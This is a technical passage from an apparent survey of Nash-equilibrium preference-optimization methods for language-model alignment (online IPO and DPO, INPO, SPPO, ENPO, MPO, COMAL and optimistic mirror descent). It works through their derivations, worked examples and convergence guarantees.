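Individual updates differ even though the averages agree. When the policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) from the earlier example samples C and then A, Nash-MD-PG changes the logits of A, B and C by −0.064, −0.032 and +0.097. Online IPO, rescaled to have the same average step, changes them by −0.085, 0 and +0.085. It raises the log-probability of one sampled response and lowers that of the other, and the two effects on every other response's logit cancel.

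Calandriello and colleagues call this update contrastive and compare its variance with that of an update using only g(y). The contrastive estimate is the average of two one-response estimates, one for each order of the pair. These have the same variance, so averaging them cannot increase it. The paper proves that the variance falls under an additional condition on the policy and the preferences. A reduction does not require this condition, but when it holds, the two estimates are not positively correlated, so averaging them at least halves the variance.

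The one-response estimate in this comparison also subtracts the penalty of the second response, which Nash-MD-PG does not do. At the policy above, the variance of the actual Nash-MD-PG update with β = 0, summed over the three logits, is about 0.018, compared with 0.012 for online IPO. Both methods generate two responses and query the preference model once, but online IPO also computes a gradient for the second response.

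*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* describes online IPO as a self-play policy gradient on groups of two responses with a leave-one-out baseline. The baseline subtracted from each response's payoff comes from the rest of its group, which here is one other response.

### Online DPO stops somewhere else

Developers can make DPO online in the same way, by sampling both responses from the current policy. DPO treats τ · s(y) as a Bradley–Terry score, so the matching condition for fitted scores applies, with the policy itself as the pool. Online DPO is stationary when, for every response y,

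P(y ≻ π) = average over y' from π of σ( τ · [s(y) − s(y')] )

At the regularized equilibrium, τ · [s(y) − s(y')] equals P(y ≻ π) − P(y' ≻ π). That generally does not satisfy the condition.

Suppose there are only two responses, y1 and y2, and let p be the probability that y1 beats y2. Online IPO stops when τ · [s(y1) − s(y2)] equals p − 1/2, and online DPO stops when it equals log(p/(1 − p)). The two values agree only at p = 1/2. For p = 0.9, a uniform μ and τ = 1, online IPO gives y1 a probability of 0.599, while online DPO gives it 0.9.

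If the preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the exact RLHF solution reproduces every pairwise probability and so satisfies the online DPO condition. In the example with scores 0, ln 9 and ln 2 and τ = 1, online DPO therefore has a stationary point at about (0.08, 0.75, 0.17), whereas online IPO stops at about (0.27, 0.42, 0.31).

Online DPO and online IPO can come closer together when preferences are cyclic. Solving the online DPO condition numerically for A, B and C with τ = 0.1 gives about (0.378, 0.158, 0.464), almost exactly the regularized equilibrium for τ = 0.025. All three responses win about half the time, so their implied scores are nearly equal, and σ(z) is close to 1/2 + z/4 when z is small. Online DPO therefore behaves here like online IPO with a quarter of the regularization strength.

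In the summarization experiments by Calandriello and colleagues, the tuned values of τ were 1 for online IPO and 5 for online DPO, which fits this rough ratio. However, they tried only 0.1, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10, so the match could be a coincidence.

### IPO-MD

IPO-MD combines the IPO loss with Nash-MD's sampling idea. It draws both responses from the geometric mixture m, with weight β on μ, and again treats them as fixed data. This gives online IPO at β = 0 and offline IPO on fresh pairs from μ at β = 1. Mixing with the dataset's policy ν instead of μ would interpolate between online IPO and offline IPO on the original data, but engineers often cannot compute probabilities under ν.

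Setting ν = m in the offline solution gives the same stationary condition as for Nash-MD-PG. So for a given β and τ, both methods have the same stationary point, and the mixture m is again the equilibrium for strength τ/(1−β).

Their gradients differ whenever β is above zero, because IPO-MD updates the policy on responses from m, whereas Nash-MD-PG updates it on responses from π. Repeating the derivation above with m as the sampling policy gives, for IPO-MD,

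−∇L = (4/τ) · Cov_m( P(y ≻ m) − τ · s(y), g(y) )

where Cov_m is the covariance over responses drawn from m. At the stationary point, P(y ≻ m) − τ · s(y) is the same for every response, so the covariance is zero.

Proposition 5.1 of Calandriello and colleagues gives an average of products where it should give a covariance. The two are equal only if g(y) averages to zero over responses from m, which fails for β > 0 because the mixture's normalizing constant depends on π. The printed formula would not be zero at the stationary point, although the paper derives that point correctly by another route. The exact gradients of Nash-MD-PG and IPO-MD still differ, as the proposition claims. At the policy (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) with β = 0.5, both methods lower B's logit and raise the other two. A receives 77% of the total increase under Nash-MD-PG and 69% under IPO-MD, and C receives the rest. C's share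 is larger under IPO-MD because C is more common under the mixture than under the policy.

For a language model, IPO-MD uses the same token-level approximation of m as Nash-MD-PG, but samples both responses from it. Sampling each pair therefore takes four network passes per token position, compared with three for Nash-MD-PG and two for online IPO.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) avoids running two networks per token by sampling from an exponential moving average of the trained model instead of from the mixture. The method jointly trains a defender, which answers prompts, and an attacker, which rewrites those prompts to mislead the defender. One version uses an IPO-MD loss for each. The moving average can lag behind the current model without staying close to μ. If training settles, the average catches up with the current model, and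 only the KL penalty still pulls towards μ. The attacker's and defender's payoffs also do not sum to a constant, so the equivalence with the symmetric preference game does not carry over.

### Two algorithms called online IPO

In offline IPO, ν has two roles: it supplies the pairs, and it is the opponent in the win rates. Zhou and colleagues separate these roles. Their generalized loss draws the pair from one distribution, ρ, and the opponent from another, ν:

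E over (y, y') from ρ of ( s(y) − s(y') − [P(y ≻ ν) − P(y' ≻ ν)]/τ )²

Online IPO is the name used whenever the current policy supplies the pairs, the opponent, or both. If the policy can fit every pair and ρ covers all the responses, the choice of ρ does not affect the stationary point. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* says that ρ shapes only the geometry of the update and that the game-theoretic content comes from the opponent.

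In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues compare two versions, both with the current policy as the opponent:

| | Online IPO 1 | Online IPO 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source of pairs | uniform over all responses | current policy |
| Weight on a response's signal | 1/n for each of n responses | its current probability |
| Equivalent method | online mirror descent | self-play policy gradient |
| Responses per comparison | three | two |

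Online IPO 2 is Calandriello and colleagues' algorithm. The "signal" in the table is P(y ≻ π) − τ · s(y), measured relative to its average under the distribution that supplies the pairs. If C has probability 0.01, its logit moves by only 1% of its signal in online IPO 2, even when C would beat the current policy. In online IPO 1, with three responses, the weight on C's signal is always 1/3, so a rare but strong response can recover much faster than in online IPO 2.

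With a tabular policy and a learning rate of ητn/4, one exact gradient step of online IPO 1 changes the logits θ to

(1−ητ) · θ(y) + ητ · θ_μ(y) + η · P(y ≻ π)

plus a constant that does not affect the probabilities. Here θ_μ stands for the logits of μ. This is exactly the online mirror-descent update for the regularized game. If the opponent comes from the mixture m instead, the same step is an exact Nash-MD update. Neither requires the inner optimization problem that Nash-MD-PG solves only approximately.

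The third response in online IPO 1, y'', comes from the opponent. Zhou and colleagues prove that two sampled preference judgments, one comparing y with y'' and the other comparing y' with y'', give the correct gradient on average. Online IPO 2 doesn't need y'' because y and y' already come from the opponent's distribution. The same simplification produces the target of 1/(2τ) in the offline loss.

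Uniform sampling is not possible for a language model, since almost every sequence of tokens is meaningless. Zhou and colleagues approximate it by sampling from the current policy at temperature 2, which flattens the token probabilities, and restricting each choice to the ten most likely tokens. The pairs are more varied than the policy's ordinary output, but they still depend on the policy, so the algorithm no longer matches mirror descent exactly.

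## How does iterative Nash policy optimization work?

Online IPO needs fresh responses for every gradient step. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposed INPO, an algorithm that works in a few long rounds instead. In each round, the current policy generates a large batch of responses, and a judge picks the better one in each pair. Training on that fixed dataset then approximates one full step of online mirror descent for the regularized game.

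### What a win rate costs

A mirror-descent step multiplies the probability of each response y by exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ)), so it seems to require y's win rate against the current policy. Suppose that policy gives A, B and C the probabilities (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). The win rates are then 0.55, 0.40 and 0.50. Estimating C's win rate with a standard error of 0.01 would take 2,500 yes-or-no comparisons against sampled opponents. A preference model that returns probabilities removes the noise in the individual judgements, but the opponents still vary, so the same precision still takes about 150 comparisons. A training batch may contain tens of thousands of responses, each with its own win rate to estimate.

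Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) use a rougher estimate in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Their algorithm, SPPO, samples K responses to each prompt and compares them with one another. The average result for a response y is its estimated win rate, P̂(y). The comparisons take on the order of K² queries per prompt. With K = 8, the standard error of P̂(C) is about 0.04, almost as large as the true difference between A and C.

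SPPO then fits the next policy π with the squared loss that RSPO extends, so that log(π(y)/πₜ(y)) is close to η · (P̂(y) − 1/2). The exact update subtracts the logarithm of its normalizing constant, which SPPO replaces with η/2. Wu and colleagues justify this replacement by assuming that each response in a pair is equally likely to be the certain winner. More generally, the bounds used in the Nash-MD proof show that the logarithm lies between η/2 and η/2 + η²/8. For the policy above with η = 1, it is 0.502.

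SPPO gives each response its own target log-ratio. If a prompt has only one pair and the winner is certain, the winner's log-ratio should rise to η/2 and the loser's should fall to −η/2. DPO and IPO instead subtract one response's equation from the other's, which removes the normalizing constant. But a loss on this difference can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster.

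If every round fits the update exactly, SPPO is plain mirror descent, and Wu and colleagues prove the usual 1/√T bound on the average policy's exploitability after T rounds, although the last policy can still cycle without converging.

Direct Nash optimization (DNO; Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also works in rounds and treats a response's win rate against the current policy as its reward. As in DPO, a policy's log-ratios imply a reward for each response. DNO trains the policy with a cross-entropy loss so that the difference in implied reward between two responses matches the difference in their win rates. The exact algorithm converges on average.

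The version that Rosset and colleagues trained differs from the exact algorithm in that it uses GPT-4 as the judge, includes GPT-4's own responses in the comparisons, and keeps only pairs with a large margin. Zhang and colleagues point out that it also replaces the derived loss with the DPO loss, which makes it a form of online DPO. According to Wu and colleagues, the pairs came from numerical scores that GPT-4 gave each response, so the data could not have contained a cycle of preferences.

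### Deriving the INPO loss

INPO starts from the mirror-descent step with separate penalties for leaving μ and πₜ:

πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of [ η · P(π ≻ πₜ) − ητ · KL(π ‖ μ) − (1−ητ) · KL(π ‖ πₜ) ]

Zhang and colleagues use η for the inverse of the step size, so their 1/η is η here and their τ/η is the mixing weight ητ.

The two penalties combine into a single KL divergence from the geometric mixture of πₜ and μ, so this is the online mirror-descent update met earlier. Taking the logarithm of its closed form gives

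log πₜ₊₁(y) = (1−ητ) · log πₜ(y) + ητ · log μ(y) + η · P(y ≻ πₜ) − log Zₜ

To remove the normalizing constant Zₜ, define for any candidate policy π

u(y) = log π(y) − (1−ητ) · log πₜ(y) − ητ · log μ(y)

For π = πₜ₊₁, this equals η · P(y ≻ πₜ) − log Zₜ. Subtracting the same equation for a second response y' cancels the constant:

**u(y) − u(y') = η · [ P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y' ≻ πₜ) ]**

Zhang and colleagues prove that among policies that can produce the same responses as μ, only πₜ₊₁ satisfies this for every pair. We could therefore find it by least squares if we knew the win rates. INPO replaces their difference with a single label. It draws y and y' from πₜ, asks the judge which is better, and uses η/2 as the target if y wins and −η/2 if it loses. With the winner listed first, the loss is

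**E[ ( u(y⁺) − u(y⁻) − η/2 )² ]**

The replacement works for the same reason as in IPO, with πₜ in place of ν. Because y' is sampled from πₜ, y beats it with average probability P(y ≻ πₜ), which is the win rate the update needs. The update also needs P(y' ≻ πₜ), so y must be sampled from πₜ too.

Suppose the current policy is again (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), with a uniform μ, τ = 0.1 and η = 1. C beats A in 60% of their comparisons, so the average target for u(C) − u(A) is +0.1. The fitted difference is −0.05, because the fit also uses the pairs that include B, and with those counted, A does better than C against the policy as a whole. The new policy is (0.507, 0.234, 0.259). If both responses in each pair came from the uniform policy instead, the labels would average to win rates against the uniform policy. B and C have equal win rates against it, so the fit would not reflect C's advantage over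 B against the current policy.

INPO does not have to estimate any individual win rate, but its labels are still noisy. In this example, each label sets a target of ±0.5, while the true differences are 0.05 to 0.15. With three responses, the noise averages out over many labels for the same pair. A language model may never generate the same long response twice, so the noise has to average out through what the network learns across similar responses.

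The INPO loss is also a version of the IPO loss. Apart from a constant, u(y) is the log-ratio between π and the geometric mixture, so the mixture replaces μ and the step size η replaces 1/τ. When ητ = 1, the two losses are identical, and INPO becomes the repeated substitution that can spiral outwards. With a smaller ητ, the πₜ term in the loss keeps each new policy closer to the previous one. Unlike Nash-MD, INPO does not need to sample from the mixture.

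### A few long rounds

The algorithm is a loop that starts with π₁ = μ.

1. Sample pairs of responses from the current policy πₜ.
2. Ask the preference model or an annotator which response in each pair is better.
3. Minimize the INPO loss on these labelled pairs.
4. Make the result πₜ₊₁ and return to step 1, or stop and keep it as the final policy.

During step 3, πₜ is a frozen copy of the previous round's policy. The loss weights πₜ by 1−ητ and μ by ητ. Since neither network changes, engineers can compute the log-probabilities of every response under both before training starts.

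Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds, with new prompts each time. For each prompt they generated eight responses and ran a knockout tournament, comparing winners with winners and losers with losers until one best and one worst response remained. They then compared those two directly and discarded the pair if the best response didn't win. This takes 11 comparisons, whereas comparing every pair takes 28. But the best and worst of eight are not two independent draws from πₜ, so the argument that justified the labels no longer holds exactly.

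The steps were also much larger than the small steps in the theory. In the notation used here, Zhang and colleagues chose η = 200 and τ = 1/600, which gives a mixing weight of 1/3 and a target of 100 for every pair. If we start from the uniform policy over A, B and C and take three exact steps of this size, the policy produces A almost every time after the first step, and C more than 99.8% of the time after the second and third. An opponent that always answers B beats the final policy 70% of the time. A language model probably moves much less in a round, because the learning rate was at most 5 × 10⁻⁷ and training on a finite batch stops well before the loss reaches its minimum. If so, the real step size depends on the optimizer settings as much as on η.

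### Guarantees for the average and the last policy

The theorems for INPO concern exact updates. They assume a number M such that log(π(y)/μ(y)) stays between −M and M for every response and every policy in the run. Let G be the larger of 1 and τM, and let D be the largest KL divergence from μ of any allowed policy. With a fixed step size proportional to √(D/T)/G, Zhang and colleagues show that the regret over T rounds is at most a constant times G√(DT). Dividing by T gives a bound for the average policy:

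exploitability of the average ≤ constant · G · √(D/T)

Here exploitability includes the KL penalties of the regularized game. Halving the bound takes four times as many rounds.

The last policy has its own guarantee, with steps that shrink so that ητ = 2/(t+2):

KL(π_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ 32G² / (τ²(T+1))

This bound has the same form as the Nash-MD bound. Exact updates that start at μ keep the log-ratios within 1/τ, so G is 1 and the assumption about M adds no restriction, but a trained network is not guaranteed to stay within this limit. The two guarantees also require different step sizes, so they do not both apply to the same run. ONPO, an optimistic variant of INPO, is designed to converge faster.

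Neither theorem explains why three rounds should be enough. With τ = 1/600, the bound on the last policy's KL divergence is still above two million after three rounds. Both theorems also assume that the learner has the exact value of every win rate. Zhang and colleagues left the effect of finite data to future work, and Nan and colleagues found a more serious problem there.

### Responses that never get sampled

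INPO learns only about responses that its current policy generates. Nan and colleagues prove that this can make the amount of data it needs grow exponentially with 1/τ. Their example adapts an earlier result about online DPO and has one prompt with three possible responses:

- y1 always beats y2
- y2 always beats y3
- y1 and y3 tie

The reference policy μ assigns probability ε = e^(−1/(4τ)) to each of y1 and y3, and the rest to y2. For τ = 0.02, ε is about four in a million. The regularized equilibrium is still about (0.79, 0.03, 0.18), because the penalty is weak enough for a consistent winner to overcome its low probability under μ.

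INPO starts at μ, so its first batch will probably contain only y2. Each pair then compares y2 with itself, which makes u(y) − u(y') zero under every policy, so every policy has the same loss. The fit can therefore return μ, in which case the next round starts from μ again. An opponent that always answers y1 wins almost every comparison against μ. After subtracting the penalty of τ · log(1/ε) = 1/4, its regularized payoff is still about 3/4.

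The proposition covers T rounds with n pairs each. If

4n(T+1) ≤ δ · e^(1/(4τ))

then with probability at least 1 − δ, none of the policies improves on μ and the regret grows in proportion to T. For δ = 0.1 and τ = 0.02, this means that about 6,700 pairs are likely to teach INPO nothing. For τ = 0.01, the figure is 1.8 billion. The set of allowed policies in the example includes the equilibrium and the exact mirror-descent steps from μ, so the failure comes entirely from missing data. SPPO would get stuck in the same way, since a batch of identical responses gives every one of them a win rate of one half.

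This worst case requires μ to give y1 a lower probability as τ shrinks. If that probability stayed at 1%, a few hundred samples would be enough to find y1 at any τ. The three responses in the proof are also unrelated, whereas a language model may learn from ordinary responses what would improve a rare one. The proof rules out a guarantee for INPO that holds for every μ without the exponential factor, but it does not show that INPO fails in typical fine-tuning.

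### Searching for informative opponents

Ye and colleagues (2024) had already avoided the exponential factor with a different method. As Nan and colleagues describe it, Ye's online algorithm fits an explicit preference model to all comparisons so far and computes an equilibrium policy from it. A second policy, the explorer, searches for responses where the model's estimates are still uncertain. The regret grows in proportion to √T. However, the method assumes a minimax oracle, a subroutine that solves the game for any estimated preference model. Solving that game is the hard part for a language model, and Nash-MD and INPO are meant to approximate the solution.

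ENPO (exploratory Nash preference optimization) keeps INPO's direct fitting of the policy and adds an explorer. Each round has three parts.

1. **Collecting data.** ENPO adds new pairs to a growing dataset, with one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer. It then estimates how often every stored response beats the current policy.
2. **Updating the policy.** It fits the mirror-descent equation to all stored pairs by least squares. An extra term rewards the new policy for giving high probability to fresh samples from the current one, which keeps the update from moving too far.
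3. **Choosing an explorer.** It looks for a policy whose responses would best distinguish the new policy from some alternative that the stored pairs have not yet ruled out.

The third part maximizes a ratio defined using v(y) = log(πₜ(y)/π(y)), where πₜ is the new policy and π is an alternative. The numerator is the squared difference between the average of v on samples from the current policy and its average on the explorer's responses. The denominator is a constant plus the sum, over stored pairs, of the squared difference in v between the two responses. In the three-response example, pairs that compare y2 with itself add nothing to the denominator, so the maximization tends to select an explorer that gives y1 or y3 much more probability. Once y1 appears in the data, its wins over y2 can influence the fit.

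Nan and colleagues prove that ENPO's regret grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, with only a polynomial dependence on 1/τ. The bound also depends on a measure of how often exploration can reveal something new about the allowed policies. It applies to the average policy or the best policy in the run, but not necessarily to the last one.

The proof is designed to remove the exponential factor, and its constants are very large. At τ = 0.1, the bound still exceeds the largest possible regret after 10¹⁰ rounds. The data requirement also grows quickly because ENPO goes back to estimating win rates. Under the proof's schedule, round 10 compares 110 stored responses with ten opponents each, for 1,100 comparisons, and round 100 needs about a million.

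BENPO (bonus-explorer ENPO) reduces the regret to order log T by bringing back the minimax oracle. Like the algorithm by Ye and colleagues, it rewards exploration where preferences are uncertain. But it searches for an informative response to each prompt separately, instead of training one explorer policy for all prompts. Its bound is proportional to

d · log(T·N/δ) / τ

where N is the number of candidate preference models, which must include the true one, d measures how hard they are to tell apart, and δ is the probability that the bound fails.

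| Method | Regret over T rounds | Exponential in 1/τ? | What the method requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | can grow as T | yes, in the worst case | labelled pairs from the current policy |
| Ye and colleagues | √T | no | estimated preference model, minimax oracle |
| ENPO | √T, up to logarithms | no | win-rate estimates, search for an explorer |
| BENPO | log T | no | candidate preference models, minimax and best-response oracles |

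ENPO's search is impractical for a language model because it compares every allowed policy with every other. For fine-tuning, Nan and colleagues use DENPO (direct ENPO), which takes a few gradient steps on the preference loss and, instead of searching, approximates the adversarial opponent with less computation. DENPO keeps the idea of sampling where the policy is untested, but the regret bound does not apply to it.

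## Can the unregularized equilibrium be reached?

With a fixed penalty, Nash-MD, online IPO and INPO target the regularized equilibrium, whose policy some opponents beat more than half the time. A smaller penalty weight τ reduces those opponents' advantage but slows convergence. Later algorithms target the equilibrium of the original game, either by moving the reference policy during training or by dropping the penalty and changing the update.

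### Mirror descent with a magnet

The trade-off is easy to measure in magnetic mirror descent, which Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria, and Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, developed for games such as poker. Each step improves the payoff against the current policy and pays two penalties, one for leaving a fixed policy called the magnet and one for leaving the current policy. With μ as the magnet, the step is

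πₜ₊₁ = argmax over π of [ P(π ≻ πₜ) − τ · KL(π ‖ μ) − (1/η) · KL(π ‖ πₜ) ]

and its closed form is

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ [ πₜ(y) · μ(y)^(ητ) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ)) ]^(1/(1+ητ))

This is the online mirror-descent update for the regularized game, written with a different step size. A magnetic step of size η equals an ordinary step of size η/(1+ητ), so the exact INPO update is a magnetic step too. The convergence theorem is stronger than the ones given so far. If η ≤ τ/L², then

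**KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ₊₁) ≤ KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ) / (1 + ητ)**

Here L is a constant such that changing the opponent's probabilities by a total of d changes each response's win rate by at most L · d. Unlike the one-step inequality for Nash-MD, this inequality has no added error, so the algorithm converges to π_τ with a fixed step size.

The error disappears because the proof ties it to how far the policy moved. Taking logarithms of the update and using the fixed-point equation for π_τ gives

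(1+ητ) · KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ₊₁) = KL(π_τ ‖ πₜ) − KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ πₜ) − ητ · KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ π_τ) + E

The term E arises because the step uses win rates against πₜ instead of πₜ₊₁. It is at most ηL times the distance from πₜ to πₜ₊₁ times the distance from πₜ₊₁ to π_τ. A product is at most half the sum of the squares, and by Pinsker's inequality a squared distance is at most twice the KL divergence. Therefore

E ≤ KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ πₜ) + η²L² · KL(πₜ₊₁ ‖ π_τ)

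The first part cancels against the second term on the right of the identity. The other part cancels against the third term if the step size satisfies η²L² ≤ ητ.

With τ = η = 0.1 and L = 1, each step divides the error bound by 1.01, so the bound halves about every 70 steps. In a preference game, L is at most 1/2 because preference probabilities differ from 1/2 by at most 1/2. This allows a step size of η = 4τ. The table shows the results at that step size alongside the bias in the running example.

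| τ | Steps to halve the bound | Best opponent's win rate at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 1 | 56.4% |
| 0.1 | 18 | 52.2% |
| 0.01 | 1,733 | 50.3% |

For small τ, the number of steps grows as 1/τ². At τ = 0 the update is plain mirror descent, and the theorem no longer applies.

### Moving the magnet

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization*, keep τ fixed and move the magnet instead. Their method, MPO, solves the regularized game, makes the solution the new magnet, and repeats. If πₙ is the magnet after n rounds, with π₀ = μ, the next one satisfies

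πₙ₊₁(y) ∝ πₙ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ πₙ₊₁) / τ)

The table below lists the magnets obtained from exact solutions of the running example with a uniform μ and τ = 0.1. The KL column shows KL(π⋆ ‖ πₙ), where π⋆ is the unregularized equilibrium.

| Round | A | B | C | KL | Best opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.087 | 56.7% |
| 1 | 0.437 | 0.196 | 0.366 | 0.038 | 52.2% |
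| 2 | 0.428 | 0.133 | 0.439 | 0.019 | 51.6% |
| 3 | 0.374 | 0.120 | 0.506 | 0.010 | 51.3% |
| Equilibrium | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0 | 50% |

The equation for πₙ₊₁ looks like a step of plain mirror descent with step size 1/τ. The difference is that the win rates are against the new policy πₙ₊₁ instead of the old one, and this turns the outward drift of plain self-play into an inward one. Taking logarithms as before gives

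**KL(π⋆ ‖ πₙ₊₁) = KL(π⋆ ‖ πₙ) − KL(πₙ₊₁ ‖ πₙ) − [P(π⋆ ≻ πₙ₊₁) − 1/2] / τ**

The bracket is never negative, because no policy beats π⋆. Each round therefore reduces the KL divergence between the magnet and π⋆ by at least the KL divergence between the old and new magnets, for any τ. In the example, the bracket is zero because all three responses tie with π⋆. The first round moved the magnet by 0.0495 and reduced its divergence from π⋆ by the same amount, from 0.0872 to 0.0377.

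Near the equilibrium of this example, each round divides the distance to it by 1 + 0.01/τ². One round halves the distance with τ = 0.1 and divides it by 101 with τ = 0.01, while halving it with τ = 1 takes about 70 rounds. However, the regularized game takes much longer to solve when τ is small. Moving the magnet removes the bias, but the choice of τ still affects the total computation.

It also removes much of the penalty's protection. Each round can change the ratio between two responses' probabilities by a factor of up to e^(1/τ), and these factors multiply across rounds, so the policy can end up far from μ.

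### How fast does the magnet converge?

Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that their method "attains a linear convergence rate", meaning that the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step. That rate comes from a theorem of Sokota and colleagues and applies only within one regularized game. For the sequence of magnets, Wang and colleagues prove convergence but not a rate. They show that the KL divergence to the nearest equilibrium falls in every round. If it levelled off above zero, a continuity argument would give a smallest decrease per round, and enough rounds would make the divergence negative, which is impossible. The argument does not estimate that smallest decrease. The published proof that the divergence falls differentiates KL(πₙ ‖ π), although the penalty in the game is KL(π ‖ πₙ). The identity above applies to the direction the game uses, so the divergence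 does fall.

Another theorem covers a magnet that moves after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the policy has reached the regularized equilibrium. Its proof lets that number go to infinity, which recovers the exact case. The theorem cannot hold for every fixed number of steps. If the magnet moves after every step, it always equals the current policy, and the update is plain mirror descent with step size η/(1+ητ). In the running example, take τ = 0.1 and an ordinary step size of 1. Near the equilibrium, the policy spirals outwards if the magnet moves after five or fewer steps, and inwards if it moves after six or more. With 20 steps per round, each round removes 38% of the KL divergence, compared with 50% for an exact solution.

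An appendix gives a rate for approximate solutions. After N rounds, the exploitability is at most a constant times 1/√N, if each game is solved more accurately when N is larger. But the proof replaces KL divergence with squared Euclidean distance, and it assumes that the function behind the distance has bounded curvature. The function behind KL divergence does not, because its curvature grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. So the rate applies to a different update, which has to project probabilities back into the valid range and is hard to run on a neural network. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists MPO as taking about 1/δ² steps to reach a duality gap of δ, which matches the 1/√N rate and is much slower than linear convergence.

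Researchers on other games are more cautious. *NashDreamer* (2026), which trains agents for games with hidden information, says its authors know of no convergence results for magnetic mirror descent with a switched magnet. The results for preference games do not directly contradict that statement for games with hidden information, where a player makes several decisions in sequence.

### MPO on a language model

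To train a language model, Wang and colleagues use this procedure:

1. Sample one response y from the current policy and an opponent's response y' from the magnet, which is a frozen copy of an earlier policy.
2. Use P(y ≻ y') as the reward for y, and subtract a baseline computed from one extra response.
3. Take four gradient steps on the reward, with KL penalties for leaving the magnet and for leaving the policy from the start of the iteration.
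4. After a fixed number of iterations, copy the current policy into the magnet.

Using the magnet as both reference and opponent saves memory, because training needs only one extra copy of the model. It also changes the algorithm. In the theory, the opponent is the current policy, which improves along with the learner. Here the opponent stays still for the whole round, so a fully solved round gives the best response to the magnet:

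πₙ₊₁(y) ∝ πₙ(y) · exp(P(y ≻ πₙ) / τ)

This is plain mirror descent with step size 1/τ. In the running example with τ = 0.1, the KL divergence from π⋆ rises from 0.087 to 0.207 after one round and 0.376 after two, whereas the theoretical method lowers it to 0.038 and 0.019. The convergence theorems therefore do not cover the algorithm that trained the models. In practice, a round probably stops well before reaching the best response. The experiments also ran for only three or four rounds, so they could have missed any cycling.

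Wang and colleagues tested the moving magnet against a reference policy fixed throughout training. The fixed version did clearly worse, which they interpret as confirming the theory. But a fixed reference also keeps the policy closer to its starting point, so the moving magnet's advantage could come from a weaker overall penalty. Measuring exploitability would help separate these explanations.

A variant, MPO-RT, subtracts the magnet penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss. The two forms are equivalent for exact updates if the step size is adjusted. MPO-RT improved the model much less than MPO on the safety tests. However, MPO-RT used a penalty strength of 0.02 and MPO used 0.2, so the results do not isolate the effect of where the penalty is applied.

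### COMAL

Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) propose the same outer loop in *COMAL*, short for Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm. It is a "meta-algorithm" because any method that solves the regularized game can run inside it. They trace the idea to the conceptual prox method in optimization theory and note that game researchers had already used it to train strong players, including one for the board game Stratego.

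The convergence theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to exactly the responses that μ can produce. It then shows that the magnets converge to an equilibrium of the original game, again without a rate. The assumption keeps every probability away from zero throughout the run, and the proof uses this to show that the limit is an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues also prove convergence when each game is solved approximately, as long as the KL error in round t is at most a constant divided by t⁴. Mirror descent reaches any given accuracy quickly within a round, so the number of inner steps needs to grow only as log t. The constant is extremely small, about 10⁻³⁰ for the running example, because it depends exponentially on the inverse of the smallest equilibrium probability. The condition is only sufficient, and the example above converges with far less accurate solutions.

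They tested the algorithms on a game with three responses a, b and c, where b beats a and c beats b 90% of the time, and a beats c 80% of the time. The equilibrium is (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Starting from (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) with plenty of samples:

- Iterative DPO jumped between policies that almost always gave the same response.
- Iterative IPO, which uses the previous policy as its reference, cycled in the same way as plain mirror descent, as did SPPO.
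- INPO converged, but to the regularized equilibrium.
- COMAL reached the equilibrium of the original game.

For language models, Liu and colleagues ran INPO inside COMAL. INPO draws both responses in each pair from its current policy, so the opponent improves during the round, as the theory requires. They fine-tuned a model with 1.5 billion parameters for up to 42 iterations, up from three in the original INPO experiments. Progress with INPO stalled after about 12 iterations, and they then replaced the reference policy with the current one. The run kept improving for longer than INPO alone did, and its best checkpoint won 51.3% of comparisons against INPO's best.

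Updating the reference when progress stalls follows the theory, since a stalled run may have reached the regularized equilibrium. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may also have overfitted. They cut the step size to a fifth of its previous value when they changed the reference, so we cannot attribute the later improvement to the new reference alone.

### Forecasting the opponent

Moving the magnet works because each new policy accounts for win rates against itself, but finding that policy requires solving a game in every round. Optimistic multiplicative weights avoids the inner game by forecasting those win rates. It maintains two policies:

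πₜ(y) ∝ π̂ₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ₋₁))

π̂ₜ₊₁(y) ∝ π̂ₜ(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ πₜ))

The first line makes a provisional step using the previous win rates, and the second repeats the step using the win rates against the resulting policy. Eliminating π̂ gives

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) · exp( η · [ 2 · P(y ≻ πₜ) − P(y ≻ πₜ₋₁) ] )

The bracket is the latest win rate plus its latest change, which is a simple forecast of the win rate against πₜ₊₁. If C's win rate falls from 0.52 to 0.51, the update uses 0.50. The method therefore starts to slow C's growth while C is still winning, which is enough to reverse the drift. In the running example with η = 1, the KL divergence from π⋆ falls by about 1% per step near the equilibrium, so it halves every 68 steps. Plain mirror descent with the same step size increases the divergence by about 1% per step.

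Chen and colleagues prove that the last iterate of this method converges to an equilibrium of the original game at a linear rate, without any penalty. They assume that the game has an equilibrium with full support, which gives every response positive probability. The step size must satisfy ηL < 1/2, which holds for any η below 1 in a preference game. The linear rate begins only after a burn-in period, during which the policy may oscillate and the probabilities of responses that have become very rare must recover.

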